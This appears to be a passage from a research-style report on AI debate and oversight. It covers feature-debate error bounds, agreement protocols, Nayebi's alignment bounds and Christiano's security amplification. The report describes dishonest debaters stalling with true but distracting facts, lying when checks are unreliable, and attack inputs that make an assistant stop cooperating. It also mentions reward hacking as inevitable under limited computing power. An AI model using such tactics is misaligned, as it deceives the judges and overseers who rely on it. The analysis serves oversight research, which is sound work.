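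Suppose the true damages are $40,000. If lawyer 1 claims $60,000, lawyer 2 disproves it and says the damages are zero, and the judge believes her. Lawyer 2 cannot disprove a claim of $40,000, so lawyer 1 tells the truth, and the judge reaches the right figure without knowing the range of possible damages. The method would fail if both lawyers had to speak at the same time, because lawyer 2 would have to choose which figure to disprove before hearing lawyer 1's claim.

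Only evidence counts toward the limit here, so lawyer 1 is free to name a figure. The judge relies on the threat that lawyer 2 would refute a false one, though lawyer 2 never has to do so. This works only if lawyer 2 can disprove any false figure lawyer 1 might name. It fails in an obfuscated argument, where the honest debater knows that something is wrong but has nothing specific to refute.

### Feature debate

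To study AI debate in particular, Kovařík and Carey define a game called feature debate, in which the debaters can reveal facts but cannot make broader claims. The world is an infinite list of features *w*₁, *w*₂, …, each a number between 0 and 1. The correct answer to the question is the value of some function *f* of these features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know the whole list. Each gives a number as an answer, and then they take turns revealing a feature until each has revealed *N*. A coin toss decides who starts.

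The judge knows how likely each possible world was beforehand, and updates on the 2*N* revealed features as if they had turned up by chance, ignoring the debaters' reasons for choosing them. Let *b* be the judge's final estimate of *f*, and let *a*₁ and *a*₂ be the two answers. Debater 1 receives

*u*₁ = |*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|,

and debater 2 receives the negative of this. Whoever is closer to the judge's estimate wins, so the debater with the higher answer tries to raise *b* and the other tries to lower it.

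Under optimal play, only two final estimates are possible. Let *b*_low be the estimate when the debater arguing for the lower answer speaks last, and *b*_high the estimate when the debater arguing for the higher answer speaks last. Speaking last is never a disadvantage, so *b*_low ≤ *b*_high. An answer outside the range from *b*_low to *b*_high loses on average to any answer inside it, and all the answers inside do equally well against each other. The debate's error is therefore the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range.

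If the question depends on at most *N* features, the error is zero. An honest debater can reveal all the relevant features in *N* turns, and the judge's estimate then equals the true answer, *f*(*w*), whatever the opponent adds. Either debater can do this, so *b*_low and *b*_high both equal *f*(*w*), and any other answer loses.

A debate can become useless when the question depends on *N* + 1 features instead of *N*, even though the judge hears 2*N* facts. Half of those facts come from an opponent, who can spend every turn on irrelevant features.

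### Unfair, unstable and distracting questions

A question is unfair when one side needs more facts than the other to make its case. Suppose a building is safe only if all *K* of its supports are sound. Alice correctly says that it is safe, and Bob says it isn't. Alice has to show the judge every support, while Bob only has to avoid mentioning them. If each support is equally likely to be sound or not, and Alice shows one in each of her three turns, the judge ends up giving the building a 1/2^(*K*−3) chance of being safe, which is less than 1% with ten supports.

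If only one support is missing from Alice's list, the estimate is 1/2, so the error is 1/2. Kovařík and Carey reach the maximum error of 1 with *N* + 1 features by letting each feature take any value from 0 to 1 and setting *f* to 1 only if all of them are exactly 1. The judge gives a hidden feature no chance of being exactly 1, so even when all of them are, the estimate stays at 0 because Alice runs out of turns before she can reveal the last one. A world where every feature is exactly 1 is possible but has probability zero, so the average error in this example is zero.

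An example with an average error of 1/2 uses the parity, also called exclusive-or, of *N* + 1 features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. As long as one of them is hidden, the judge considers odd and even equally likely and estimates 1/2. If Alice gives the true answer and Bob answers 1/2, Bob wins by revealing none of these features, because Alice can reveal only *N* of them. Both debaters therefore answer 1/2, while the truth is always 0 or 1, so the error is 1/2 in every world.

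Parity can also make a debate unstable. Suppose there are ten relevant features, and the judge thinks each has a 1% chance of being 1, but all ten are. The judge initially puts the probability that the number of ones is odd at 9%. After one debater reveals a 1, the probability rises to 92%, and after another 1 it falls to 7%. Each further reveal reverses the verdict again, even though the judge is confident after every turn.

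A distracting fact, such as the passport delay in the holiday debate, looks fatal until someone supplies another fact that makes it harmless. In Kovařík and Carey's version, the original function is multiplied by

*S*(*x*, *y*) = 0 if *x* = 1 and *y* ≠ 1, and *S*(*x*, *y*) = 1 otherwise.

Here *x* = 1 is the problem and *y* = 1 is the fix. Both seem so unlikely in advance that the judge ignores them. When the dishonest debater reveals *x* = 1, the judge's estimate drops to 0, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal *y* = 1.

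With several such pairs, a dishonest debater can stall until the debate ends. Suppose an honest debater has eight turns and needs five to make the basic case. Answering three distractions uses up the rest, so a fourth forces the honest debater to leave either a distraction unanswered or part of the case unproved. If each distraction takes two facts to explain, two distractions are too many. Everything the dishonest debater reveals is true, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

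### Last-mover advantage as a warning sign

In the unstable parity debate, whoever speaks last wins. A last speaker who wants the judge to believe "odd" can reveal another 1 if the number of 1s revealed so far is even, or something irrelevant if it is already odd. When each debater has three turns, the judge's final probability for "odd" is then at least 92%, compared with at most about 9% if the last speaker argues for "even".

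More generally, when both debaters give optimal answers, the one who argues second gains exactly the difference between the two answers. That difference can be as large as the width of the range, *b*_high − *b*_low. One end of the range must be at least half the width away from the truth, so the error must be at least that large. In the parity example the width is at least 0.82, so the error is at least 0.41. The actual error is over 0.9, because ten ones is an even number of ones and the debate can end with the judge believing "odd".

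A designer can test a debate's result without knowing the right answer by running the debate again with the speaking order reversed. If the rewards change a lot, the result is probably unreliable. Kovařík and Carey recommend this simple check, although they note that people may also favour the first speaker because first impressions tend to stick.

The check can reveal an error but can't rule one out, so a small last-mover advantage is weak evidence that a debate has found the truth. In the parity question with evenly balanced features, the estimate is 1/2 whoever speaks last, so reversing the order changes nothing, but the error is still 1/2. In the question about sound supports, the false answer can win in either order.

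### When a few facts are enough

A short debate works better when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, as the pros and cons of a car roughly are. Suppose the question is how likely the car is to last another five years. The calculation is easiest in log-odds, because the effects of independent facts add up. If the probability that the car will last is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds here are the base-2 logarithm of the odds. A fact that is twice as likely if the car will last as if it won't adds 1 to the log-odds, and a fact that is four times as likely adds 2.

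Each debater's best strategy is to reveal their strongest facts. After *N* rounds, the log-odds are

prior + (the *N* strongest facts for) − (the *N* strongest facts against).

Suppose the judge starts at even odds, which is 0. The facts in favour of the car have strengths of 3, 1 and 1, and those against it have strengths of 2, 2 and 2. With all the evidence, the log-odds are 5 − 6 = −1, which is a probability of one in three. The debate gives:

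| Rounds | Total for | Total against | Log-odds | Judge's probability | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 67% | 33 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 50% | 17 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | −1 | 33% | 0 |

With one round, the judge favours the wrong side because the case for the car rests on one strong fact, while the case against it is spread over three. The error depends on the difference between the amounts of evidence the two sides have left to present. If those amounts are equal, the judge reaches the right probability, however large they are. The judge adds up the evidence, so the order of speaking doesn't matter, and the last-mover check would not have caught the error in the one-round debate.

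The debate can also stop early without changing who wins. If the debaters reveal their strongest facts first, a debater's next fact cannot be stronger than their last one. Suppose Alice has answered 80% and Bob 20%, with ten rounds planned. Alice wins if the final log-odds are above 0, the midpoint between their answers. After four rounds, the log-odds are +5 and Bob's latest fact had a strength of 0.5. His six remaining facts can lower the log-odds by at most 3, so he can't win, and the judge can skip the last twelve facts.

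Kovařík and Carey also bound how far the judge's estimate can be from the truth. If at most *K* facts matter, then after *N* rounds each of the remaining *K* − 2*N* can shift the log-odds by no more than the stronger of the two latest facts. In the car example, the latest facts after two rounds have strengths of 1 and 2, and two of the six facts are still hidden. The true log-odds are therefore within 4 of the judge's 0, so the true probability could be anywhere from 6% to 94%. The actual answer is 33%, so even a few strong hidden facts can make this bound nearly useless.

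These results assume the facts are independent. If the three facts against the car came from the same mechanic's report, they might be worth only 2 in total instead of 6. The true log-odds would then be 5 − 2 = +3, a probability of 89%, but a judge who added the facts up separately would still say 33%. A biased starting point can also change the estimate. If the judge began at odds of two to one in favour of the car, the estimate after three rounds would be 50% instead of 33%. But the starting point makes no difference when a question depends on a few features and the debaters reveal them all.

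A short debate can also get close to the truth when some features matter much less than others. Kovařík and Carey consider arguments that reveal one binary digit of a feature at a time, with each digit halving the range of values the feature could have. They assume that the first feature can change the answer by at most *L*/2, the second by at most *L*/4, and so on. The honest debater reveals the first digit of feature 1, then the next digit of feature 1 and the first of feature 2, then one more digit each of features 1, 2 and 3, and continues in this way. After 1 + 2 + … + *n* digits, the remaining uncertainty is at most

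*L*·(*n* + 2)/2^(*n*+1).

They conclude that the error after *N* rounds is at most *L*/2^⌊√*N*⌋, where ⌊√*N*⌋ is √*N* rounded down. For *N* = 25 this would be *L*/32, but the last step of their proof contains an arithmetic mistake. The first 21 digits leave an uncertainty of *L*/16, and each of the next four reduces it by *L*/256, so the error after 25 rounds is only guaranteed to be at most 3*L*/64, or about *L*/21. If *L* were $640,000 in a debate about the price of a house, the error could be as large as $30,000, rather than the formula's $20,000.

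An example shows that 3*L*/64 is also the best possible guarantee. Suppose every digit is 0, but the judge expects almost every digit to be 1, and *f* adds up the features with the weights above. The honest debater reveals the 25 most important digits, while the opponent reveals digits that hardly matter. The true value of *f* is 0, but the judge still expects nearly 3*L*/64. The published formula is correct from 64 rounds onwards, because the uncertainty eventually shrinks faster than the formula requires.

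### If debaters can lie or make broader claims

The feature debate model leaves out lying because an opponent can point to a lie and the judge can check that feature. The judge can check only one feature per debate, but that is enough if a debater loses after a single proven lie. The check works less well at the end of the debate, since nobody can answer the last speaker. The judge would have to save the check for the last claim or give the opponent one more turn to challenge it.

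Unreliable checks also give a debater who is about to lose badly a reason to lie. Suppose a successful lie turns a loss of *u* into a gain of *u*, while a debater caught lying receives the minimum reward of −1. If the judge catches 90% of lies, lying raises the debater's expected reward only when *u* is above 0.82.

Allowing broader claims makes the hard questions much easier. In the dispute about the building, Alice can claim that all the supports are sound, and Bob must name one that isn't. To counter stalling, she can claim that every problem of a certain kind has its fix, and Bob must name one that doesn't. As an earlier section showed, debaters can also settle the parity question by making claims about blocks of entries, provided their opponents can challenge those claims.

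Kovařík and Carey expect such claims to be critical to the success of debate. They imagine a dispute over whether a picture shows a dog or a cat, where the judge can inspect only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch is the dog's ear, and the other says it is a collar on a white cat. They keep arguing until one of them contradicts an earlier claim or makes a claim about a single pixel. The drawback is that the rules must track what each debater has committed to and define what counts as a contradiction.

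### If the judge allows for selection

A more sophisticated judge could learn from what the debaters leave out. If any support in the building were unsound, Bob could win by revealing it. If he talks about something else, the judge can conclude that all the supports are sound, even if Alice has only one turn.

Economists call the general version of this argument unravelling. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their products and want the highest possible price. The seller of the best product will prove its quality. Buyers then know that anyone who stays silent has something worse, so the seller of the second-best product proves its quality too, and so on down to the worst. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025) shows that buyers can sustain this outcome by holding sceptical beliefs, which means assuming the worst consistent with what the seller has proved.

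A cap on evidence can prevent unravelling. Unravelling is safest when a speaker can prove in a single message everything they could prove with unlimited time, which Lipman and Seppi called the full reports condition. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. Playing a sonata proves that the pianist can play classical music but doesn't show whether they can play blues. Similarly, a debater who has spent every turn answering distractions may leave the last one unanswered only because time ran out, so a judge who treated that silence as an admission would reward the opponent for stalling.

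How much a judge can infer from evidence that isn't shown can also depend on convention. Lipman describes a model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a seller can show only one of a product's attributes, and the buyer pays according to how many are good. Suppose there are ten, each equally likely to be good or bad, so the buyer initially expects five good ones. If the seller shows a good attribute picked at random, the estimate rises only to about 5.005, because almost every product has at least one. The buyer learns much more if everyone expects the seller to show the first good attribute on an agreed list. Showing the first attribute then raises the estimate to 5.5, and showing the fifth lowers it to 3.5 because the first four must be bad.

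A judge can also infer less from silence if the speaker may have no evidence. Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the seller has proof of it only half the time. Sellers with proof of low quality stay silent, and the buyer can't tell them apart from sellers with no proof. The buyer's estimate after silence, *v*, then satisfies *v*² + 2*v* − 1 = 0, so silence lowers the estimate from 0.5 to about 0.41. If every seller had proof, silence would lower it to 0.

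A debater who doesn't name a flaw in a long argument may likewise have failed to find one. Allowing for how debaters select evidence doesn't help the judge with the parity question either, but for a different reason. No single feature favours odd or even, so the judge can't infer anything when a debater leaves a feature out.

Even a naive judge can do well if they can hear enough evidence. Lipman credits Milgrom and Roberts with showing that a judge of limited sophistication can still learn the whole truth when speakers have opposing interests and can prove any true fact. Feature debate with enough rounds gives a similar result. When there are too few rounds to present all the relevant facts, the judge needs either claims that the opponent can challenge or a good idea of why each debater chose the facts they presented.

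## How much honest parties must say to reach agreement

When the facts are spread among several honest people, a cap on messages may keep them from sharing all they know, but they can reach the same opinion with far less communication. If two honest people start from the same beliefs, the number of messages they need depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much they know.

### Two people exchanging estimates

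Aumann proved in 1976 that two people's estimates of the probability of an event must be equal if three conditions hold. First, both update their probabilities correctly as they learn. Second, they have a common prior, which means that they once gave the same probability to every possible state of the world, though each may have learned different things since. Third, their current estimates are common knowledge, which means that both know both estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on.

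Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 70% and Bob puts it at 40%. Once they share these estimates, each learns that the other has seen something pointing the other way. Both may change their minds and have to report again. If the number of possible states is finite, they eventually settle on the same estimate, but Aumann's theorem doesn't establish how long this takes. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that it doesn't take absurdly long, although Aaronson had set out to prove that it could, which would have explained why honest people still disagree.

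Let *f* be the quantity they want to estimate, a number between 0 and 1, and let *a* and *b* be Alice's and Bob's current estimates. They (ε, δ)-agree if

Pr(|*a* − *b*| > ε) ≤ δ,

where the probability is over the possible states of the world, weighted by the common prior. Aaronson proves that if they take turns announcing their estimates, they (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. To agree within 25 percentage points with probability at least 75%, they need at most 64 messages, whether each has read one page or a million books.

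The proof tracks the average square of their estimates. When Alice announces *a*, Bob combines it with what he already knows and forms a new estimate *b*. Over all the cases in which Alice would have announced the same *a*, Bob's new estimates average out to *a*. It follows that

average of *b*² − average of *a*² = average of (*b* − *a*)².

If they still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the right-hand side is more than δε². Bob's next announcement has the same effect on Alice's estimate, so every message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square can't exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) messages. A more careful count reduces the limit to a quarter of that. The average square starts at μ² or higher, where μ is their shared starting estimate, and it can't rise above μ, so it can grow by at most μ − μ², which is never more than 1/4. This reduces the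 64 messages to 16.

So far, the bound limits the number of messages but not their length, and a single estimate could have a million digits. Aaronson therefore imagines a listener, Charlie, who has the same prior and hears only the conversation. On each turn, the speaker says whether their own estimate is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it, which takes two bits. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though the constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to make small, is 3,072. In the example above, that allows up to 196,608 messages, or about 49 kilobytes.

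Taking turns to announce estimates can also use more messages than necessary. In one of Aaronson's examples it takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because each bit that settles one disagreement creates another. A different method needs only one message from each person, and the message's length doesn't depend on ε. The bits in each message become gradually less reliable. The disagreement caused by a drop in reliability grows with the square of the drop, so many small drops cause less disagreement than one abrupt stop.

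In general, both people have to speak to reach agreement. Suppose Alice knows a bit *x*, Bob knows a bit *y*, and they want to agree on the value of *f* = (2*x* + *y*)/3. If only Alice speaks, Bob knows the exact value, but Alice's best estimate is still off by 1/6. If only Bob speaks, his best estimate is off by 1/3. Similarly, letting the debaters write more won't help much if the judge holds some of the facts and can't speak.

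### Agreement without truth

Suppose the lamp from the parity debate has a log of only two entries, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Alice has seen the first and Bob the second, and the lamp is on if exactly one entry is 1. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that it is on, so they agree before either speaks and learn nothing by announcing their estimates. If each had instead reported the entry they saw, which is one bit, both would know whether the lamp is on.

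Aaronson counts only how long the agents take to agree with each other, and calls it irrelevant whether they agree with external reality. Finding the truth can take much more communication. If *f* is a randomly chosen function of two *n*-bit strings, one held by Alice and one by Bob, they must exchange on the order of *n* bits to estimate its value within 0.1 with high probability, whereas the bound for agreement does not depend on *n*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question when the estimate that two people agree on is approximately correct. Two honest advisers who quickly give a judge the same answer may not have mentioned the facts that would have changed it.

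Even the guarantee of agreement depends on the common prior. If the prior is badly wrong, the states in which Alice and Bob fail to agree could be the ones that occur. Aaronson conjectures that for some questions, agreement in every possible state would require on the order of *n* bits.

People also rarely behave as the model requires. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. Under the model, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average. Someone who expects to move the other person by a few points at most is not reasoning this way, so 1/(δε²) would be an unwise forecast for human conversations.

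### Many people and many values

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) extended this model to groups of people and AI systems with many things to agree on. A revised version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), gives the current results. The extended model has *N* agents and *M* tasks. Each task *j* has *D* possible states and an objective *f*ⱼ, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy, that scores each state from 0 to 1. The agents need not have a common prior.

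Alignment in this model means that for every task *j* and every pair of agents *i* and *k*,

Pr(|agent *i*'s expected score − agent *k*'s expected score| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ.

The agents could meet this condition by agreeing on a bad score. The condition also doesn't require an AI system to act on the agreed score, though a designer can choose an objective that identifies the best action, so that the agents at least agree about what to do.

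Nayebi proves that for some objectives and priors, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

*M*·*N*²·log(1/ε)

bits. The argument behind the logarithm needs only two agents and one task, and goes back to Aaronson. Alice knows a number *x* and Bob a number *y*, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and *f* is their average. They want to agree within 0.01 with probability 90%.

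Suppose Alice sends only four bits, which allows 16 messages. For any *y* and any message, the two estimates are within 0.01 of each other only if *x* lies in a window of width 0.04. The 16 windows together cover at most 0.64 of the possible values of *x*, so the chance of agreement is at most 64%. Alice must therefore send at least five bits, and by the same argument so must Bob. Six bits each are enough, since they can round their numbers and send the results. In general, each must send at least log((1 − δ)/(4ε)) bits, so making ε ten times smaller adds only about three bits.

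Nayebi's theorem leaves the constant unspecified. The following counts treat it as 1, with logarithms to base 2 and ε = 0.01, so they give only a rough idea of the scale:

| Tasks | Agents | *M*·*N*²·log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 27 bits |
| 5 | 10 | 3,322 bits (415 bytes) |
| 1,000 | 100 | 66 million bits (8.3 megabytes) |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 664 million bits (83 megabytes) |

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, and recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives instead. The bound supports the first claim only if the number of objectives is astronomically large. Computers can exchange 83 megabytes in seconds, though people would have to read about a hundred books aloud to convey as much. The exchange becomes infeasible even for computers if each possible state needs its own objective and a state is described by, say, 100 yes/no facts, which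 makes about 10^30 objectives. The theorem also proves only that some sets of objectives require this much communication. Real values may need less, because they may overlap, so that settling one disagreement settles others.

The factor *N*² comes from adding up the communication for every pair of agents, and agents who pool what they know can sometimes avoid it. Suppose ten people each know a number between 0 and 1 and want to agree on the average within 0.01. Nine of them send the tenth their numbers, rounded to eight bits each. The tenth works out the average and sends it back to each of them, again in eight bits. Everyone's estimate is then within 0.004 of the announced average, so no two estimates differ by more than 0.008. This takes 144 bits, compared with 664 from the formula, and the total grows in proportion to *N*. Aaronson's bound for larger groups also grows in proportion to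 *N*: if the agents have a common prior and communicate through a hub, order *N*/(δε²) messages are enough for every pair to agree. The quadratic growth therefore seems to depend on counting each pair separately.

### When priors differ and thinking takes time

Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement if the agents can compute without limit. For each task, they exchange messages until their beliefs are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and continue as in Aaronson's method. The number of messages is at most of order

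*M*·*N*²·*D* + *M*³·*N*⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers the communication needed for the agents to find a common prior, and the second covers the communication needed to agree once they have one. With five tasks, ten agents, 1,000 states per task, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the first term is 500,000 and the second is about 10^15, again leaving out constants. The lower bound for the same case was 3,322 bits. Part of the gap comes from assuming that the agents pass messages around a ring, the slowest arrangement. Sending two-bit messages instead of exact estimates doesn't change the upper bound.

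Nayebi describes the upper and lower bounds as closely matched, but this is true only for a restricted class of methods and ignores polynomial terms such as the second one above. In these methods, the agents first find a common prior by solving a particular set of equations, and each bit can change the likelihood of a message by only a limited factor. The lower bound for this class is of order

*M*·*N*²·(*D*·ν + log(1/ε)),

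where ν measures how far apart the agents' priors are. For five tasks, ten agents, a million states and ν = 0.1, it gives about 50 million bits, or six megabytes. Nobody has shown that every method must pay for the number of states in this way. If the agents already have a common prior, ν is zero and the extra cost disappears.

The known guarantees are far worse when agents have limited computing power. Aaronson shows that two agents with a common prior can imitate perfect reasoners by drawing random samples, in a time that doesn't depend on how much they know but is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Nayebi calculates that a similar method for two agents with a common prior, one task and very loose targets of ε = δ = 1/2 could take a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one method, and Aaronson expects that both his procedure and its analysis can be improved considerably.

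Nayebi proves that agents who learn about each other by random sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples to find a difference of size ν between their priors, a limit that better analysis can't remove. If they disagree only about a one-in-a-million case, they may have to draw about a million samples. Nayebi takes this to mean that reward hacking, where an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, is inevitable when there are many possible states and the agents have limited computing power. The theorem covers only random sampling. An opponent who knows where the rare case is can name it, much as Bob names the bad gate in cross-examination.

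Noise harms agreement less than limited computing does, and the right kind helps. An agent who only approximates an estimate may send the wrong message when the true value lies on the border between two messages. In Aaronson's protocol, the agents add small random errors to everything they send, which hides these mistakes and keeps the number of messages at order 1/(δε²). The noise must vary smoothly, since Nayebi notes that uniform noise does not suffice for convergence. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) extends Aumann's theorem to people who have only approximate common knowledge of each other's estimates, as they would over a noisy channel. Their estimates may then differ by at most an amount that depends on how good the approximation is.

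In a June 2026 talk, Nayebi argued that anything inefficient for ideal, cooperative reasoners should be avoided in practice. This is a reasonable warning against trying to agree on everything, but a debate judge needs only one verdict, and the debaters never have to agree with each other. The bound matters more if people want to use debate to teach an AI system a long list of separate values.

### Short messages that lead to good decisions

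People often talk to choose an action, which may require neither full agreement nor all the facts. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies when a short conversation is enough. Alice and Bob each privately observe one of *n* possibilities and send messages. Charlie, who sees only these messages, then picks one of *m* actions. All three receive the same reward, between −1 and 1, so their goals are aligned by assumption and the only difficulty is that they know different things.

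CC measures difficulty as the smallest number of bits any method needs to reach a chosen level of expected reward. A method that uses few bits may still be very hard to find. Even if Alice sends only one bit, she must decide which observations should lead to a 1, and with 100 possible observations there are 2^100 ways to choose.

Bedaywi and colleagues avoid this search by grouping observations that hardly need to be told apart:

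1. For each action, write a table of rewards with a row for each of Alice's observations and a column for each of Bob's.
2. Choose a small number of sets of rows and sets of columns, of order 1/ε². Observations that belong to exactly the same sets form a group.
3. Replace every reward in the table with the average for its pair of groups.
4. Alice and Bob each announce which sets their observation belongs to, and Charlie chooses the action with the best average reward.

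A block is any collection of Alice's observations paired with any collection of Bob's. The sets must be chosen so that, for every block and every action, the averaging in step 3 changes the block's total probability-weighted reward by at most ε. A short conversation can divide the observations into only a few blocks, so its reward is almost the same with the simplified tables as with the originals. For a conversation of one bit, the difference is at most 4ε. The paper proves that suitable sets always exist and that a computer can find them in time polynomial in *n*.

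To come within ε of the chosen reward, a refined version of the method uses at most on the order of

2^CC · min(*m*, 2^CC)/ε²

bits, no matter how many observations are possible. Short messages therefore preserve most of the value of communication whenever CC is small. The exponential cost is the price of finding the method efficiently. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a perfect method that uses fewer than 2^(CC−2) bits, which is 256 bits when CC is 10.

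For problems small enough to run on a computer, the guarantee may not reduce communication. With two actions, CC = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 1,600 bits if the constant is 1. If there are a million possible observations, Alice and Bob can each send theirs exactly in 20 bits, or 40 in total. The formula gives the smaller number only when *n* is too large for anyone to list the observations, and the algorithm requires that list.

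In some of the paper's games, Alice and Bob agree on the best action immediately, but their expected reward is at most 2^(−CC/2). This is about 0.03 when CC is 10 and about 0.001 when CC is 20, so an early agreement may be worth less when a good decision requires more conversation. Agreement can also be temporary, since another message may change both their minds. In some games with a constant CC, they need on the order of *n* rounds to reach an agreement that lasts. With a million observations, that could mean on the order of a million rounds, even though they could share everything they know in 40 bits.

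Earlier work found conditions under which agreement does lead to good decisions. One condition is that the two people's information consists of substitutes, meaning that what Alice knows is worth less to someone who already knows what Bob knows. Two thermometers in the same room are substitutes. The two entries in the lamp's log are the opposite, because either is worthless without the other. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that the most general of these conditions implies a CC that does not grow with *n*, so their method covers those cases too.

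All of this depends on the shared reward. Alice reports her group truthfully because she also benefits when Charlie makes a better decision. In a debate, one speaker gains when the judge chooses wrongly, and a short code makes it easy for that speaker to lie.

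## The argument for short messages as protection for the judge

Capping message length limits a dishonest speaker as well as an honest one. If a judge can receive only *b* bits, at most 2^*b* different messages can reach them, and a smaller set contains fewer messages that could deceive or manipulate them. A hostile speaker will search for the worst message available, so the judge is safe only if the set contains no harmful message. Suppose one message in a trillion would make a judge behave badly. The 134 million messages of 27 bits would probably include none, but the messages of 100 bits would include about a billion billion.

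### From counting messages to a reading budget

Christiano, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, developed this argument for a related training method called iterated amplification. In that method, a person called the overseer answers hard questions with the help of many copies of an AI assistant. A new assistant learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. In 2016 Christiano described the problem of security amplification, which is how to combine many assistants into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. An attack here is a series of messages that makes an assistant stop cooperating with the person it is meant to help. It could be a threat, a clever but unsound argument, or a meaningless string that happens to trigger a fault.

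Voting among copies doesn't solve this, because it corrects only random failures, and an argument that corrupts one copy will probably corrupt every identical copy that reads it. Christiano therefore proposed limiting what each copy can read.

A high-bandwidth overseer reads as much of the material as they can in a fixed time, between 15 minutes and a day. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set. In this report's terms, that limit is a reading budget for each copy, with no cap on how much anyone writes or how much all the copies read together.

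Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10^8 inputs contained no attack, felt fairly unsafe assuming this for 10^30, and was unsure about the sizes in between. The table converts both figures.

| | 10^8 inputs | 10^30 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 27 | 100 |
| Whole words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Whole tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 1 | 6 |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

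The smaller figure comes from an estimate of how many inputs people could test. Someone who thought up a new input every 30 seconds would test about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people would test two million. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random generation would. A year's work by ten people might then find as many attacks as 20 million to two billion random tries. The search is only a proposal, and its result is a guess. Testing all 10^30 inputs is hopeless, since a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 30 trillion years.

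Because the set of possible inputs is finite, someone could also record the overseer's answer to each one and use the list in place of the overseer. With 10^8 inputs and 27-bit answers, the list would take up about 340 megabytes, small enough to store and audit. Many copies of such a list could therefore do anything a low-bandwidth overseer can.

Some of the debates in earlier sections already fit within these limits. When the judge cross-examines a circuit of a million gates by reading 23 bits, the judge could see only about eight million different strings of bits. For a trillion gates the judge reads 43 bits, which is in the range where Christiano was unsure. Any protection comes from the limit on how much the judge reads, since Alice still writes out every gate.

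Debates in ordinary language are far outside the limits. The human debaters at OpenAI wrote messages of up to 250 characters. If English carries about one bit per character, a common rough estimate, there are around 10^75 plausible messages of that length. Counting possible messages therefore does not support Irving and colleagues' suggestion to keep each statement short.

### Handling large objects without looking at them

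Two words are too few to describe a contract, so a low-bandwidth overseer has to pass large objects on by reference. Christiano's procedure for this, meta-execution, would handle a contract roughly as follows:

1. The overseer receives a short question with a label in place of the document: "Does [contract] let the seller raise the price?"
2. Without opening the label, the overseer sends smaller questions to fresh copies, such as "Does [clause 7] mention the price?"
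3. A copy that opens a label sees only the next level down. A clause opens into labelled sentences, and a sentence into labelled words.
4. Each copy returns a short reply, which may itself contain labels, and the first overseer combines the replies.

Christiano gives the example of an assistant that fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a different copy of the assistant handles each word, no copy reads the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get some copy to write the full phrase in a reply, which is harder if the copies choose their wording partly at random.

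The procedure protects the group only if splitting a question produces simpler ones. Christiano measures the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *µ*(*Q*),

where *µ*(*Q*) is the probability that a certain random process would produce it. Half the time, this process makes up a larger question and picks one of its *N* subquestions. If a subquestion *Q*′ can arise from the larger questions *Q*₁, *Q*₂, …, then

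*µ*(*Q*′) ≥ (*µ*(*Q*₁) + *µ*(*Q*₂) + …)/(2*N*).

Suppose each question splits into 16, and 64 equally likely questions lead to the same subquestion. The subquestion is then at least 64/32 = 2 times as likely as any one of those questions, so it is at least one bit simpler. If only 16 questions lead to it, it could be one bit more complex under the formula. For subquestions to be guaranteed simpler, each split must therefore discard more than log 32 = 5 bits of information about the original question. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected a better one to replace it.

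These points are all arguments, not experimental results. Christiano spent part of a summer trying meta-execution in a programming project and came away more optimistic. He later added that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### What small pieces leave out

Some skills require seeing the whole input. A translator who has learned from thousands of examples may know the right English for a French sentence without being able to explain why. If no copy may read the whole sentence, the group loses that skill and must rely on dictionaries and grammar rules. An AI system trained this way could perform worse than a less careful competitor's system, so developers might not use it.

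Christiano accepted that the overseer would be able to answer only something like the billion most common questions, but thought that enough copies might still work out everything else, including how to learn from outside experts. Critics replied that the same problem returns when the group learns from an expert. Learning in large pieces exposes the group to attack again, while learning in small pieces misses what the expert knows only as a whole.

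The same objection applies to understanding what a user wants. Someone who asks an assistant to make money does not expect it to rob a bank, but a copy that sees two words at a time may not notice that the request is incomplete. Christiano agreed that copies couldn't reliably detect such ambiguity with a small set of simple answers. He hoped they would get better at it as more of them worked together, and he regarded an early failure of this kind as incompetence rather than hostility.

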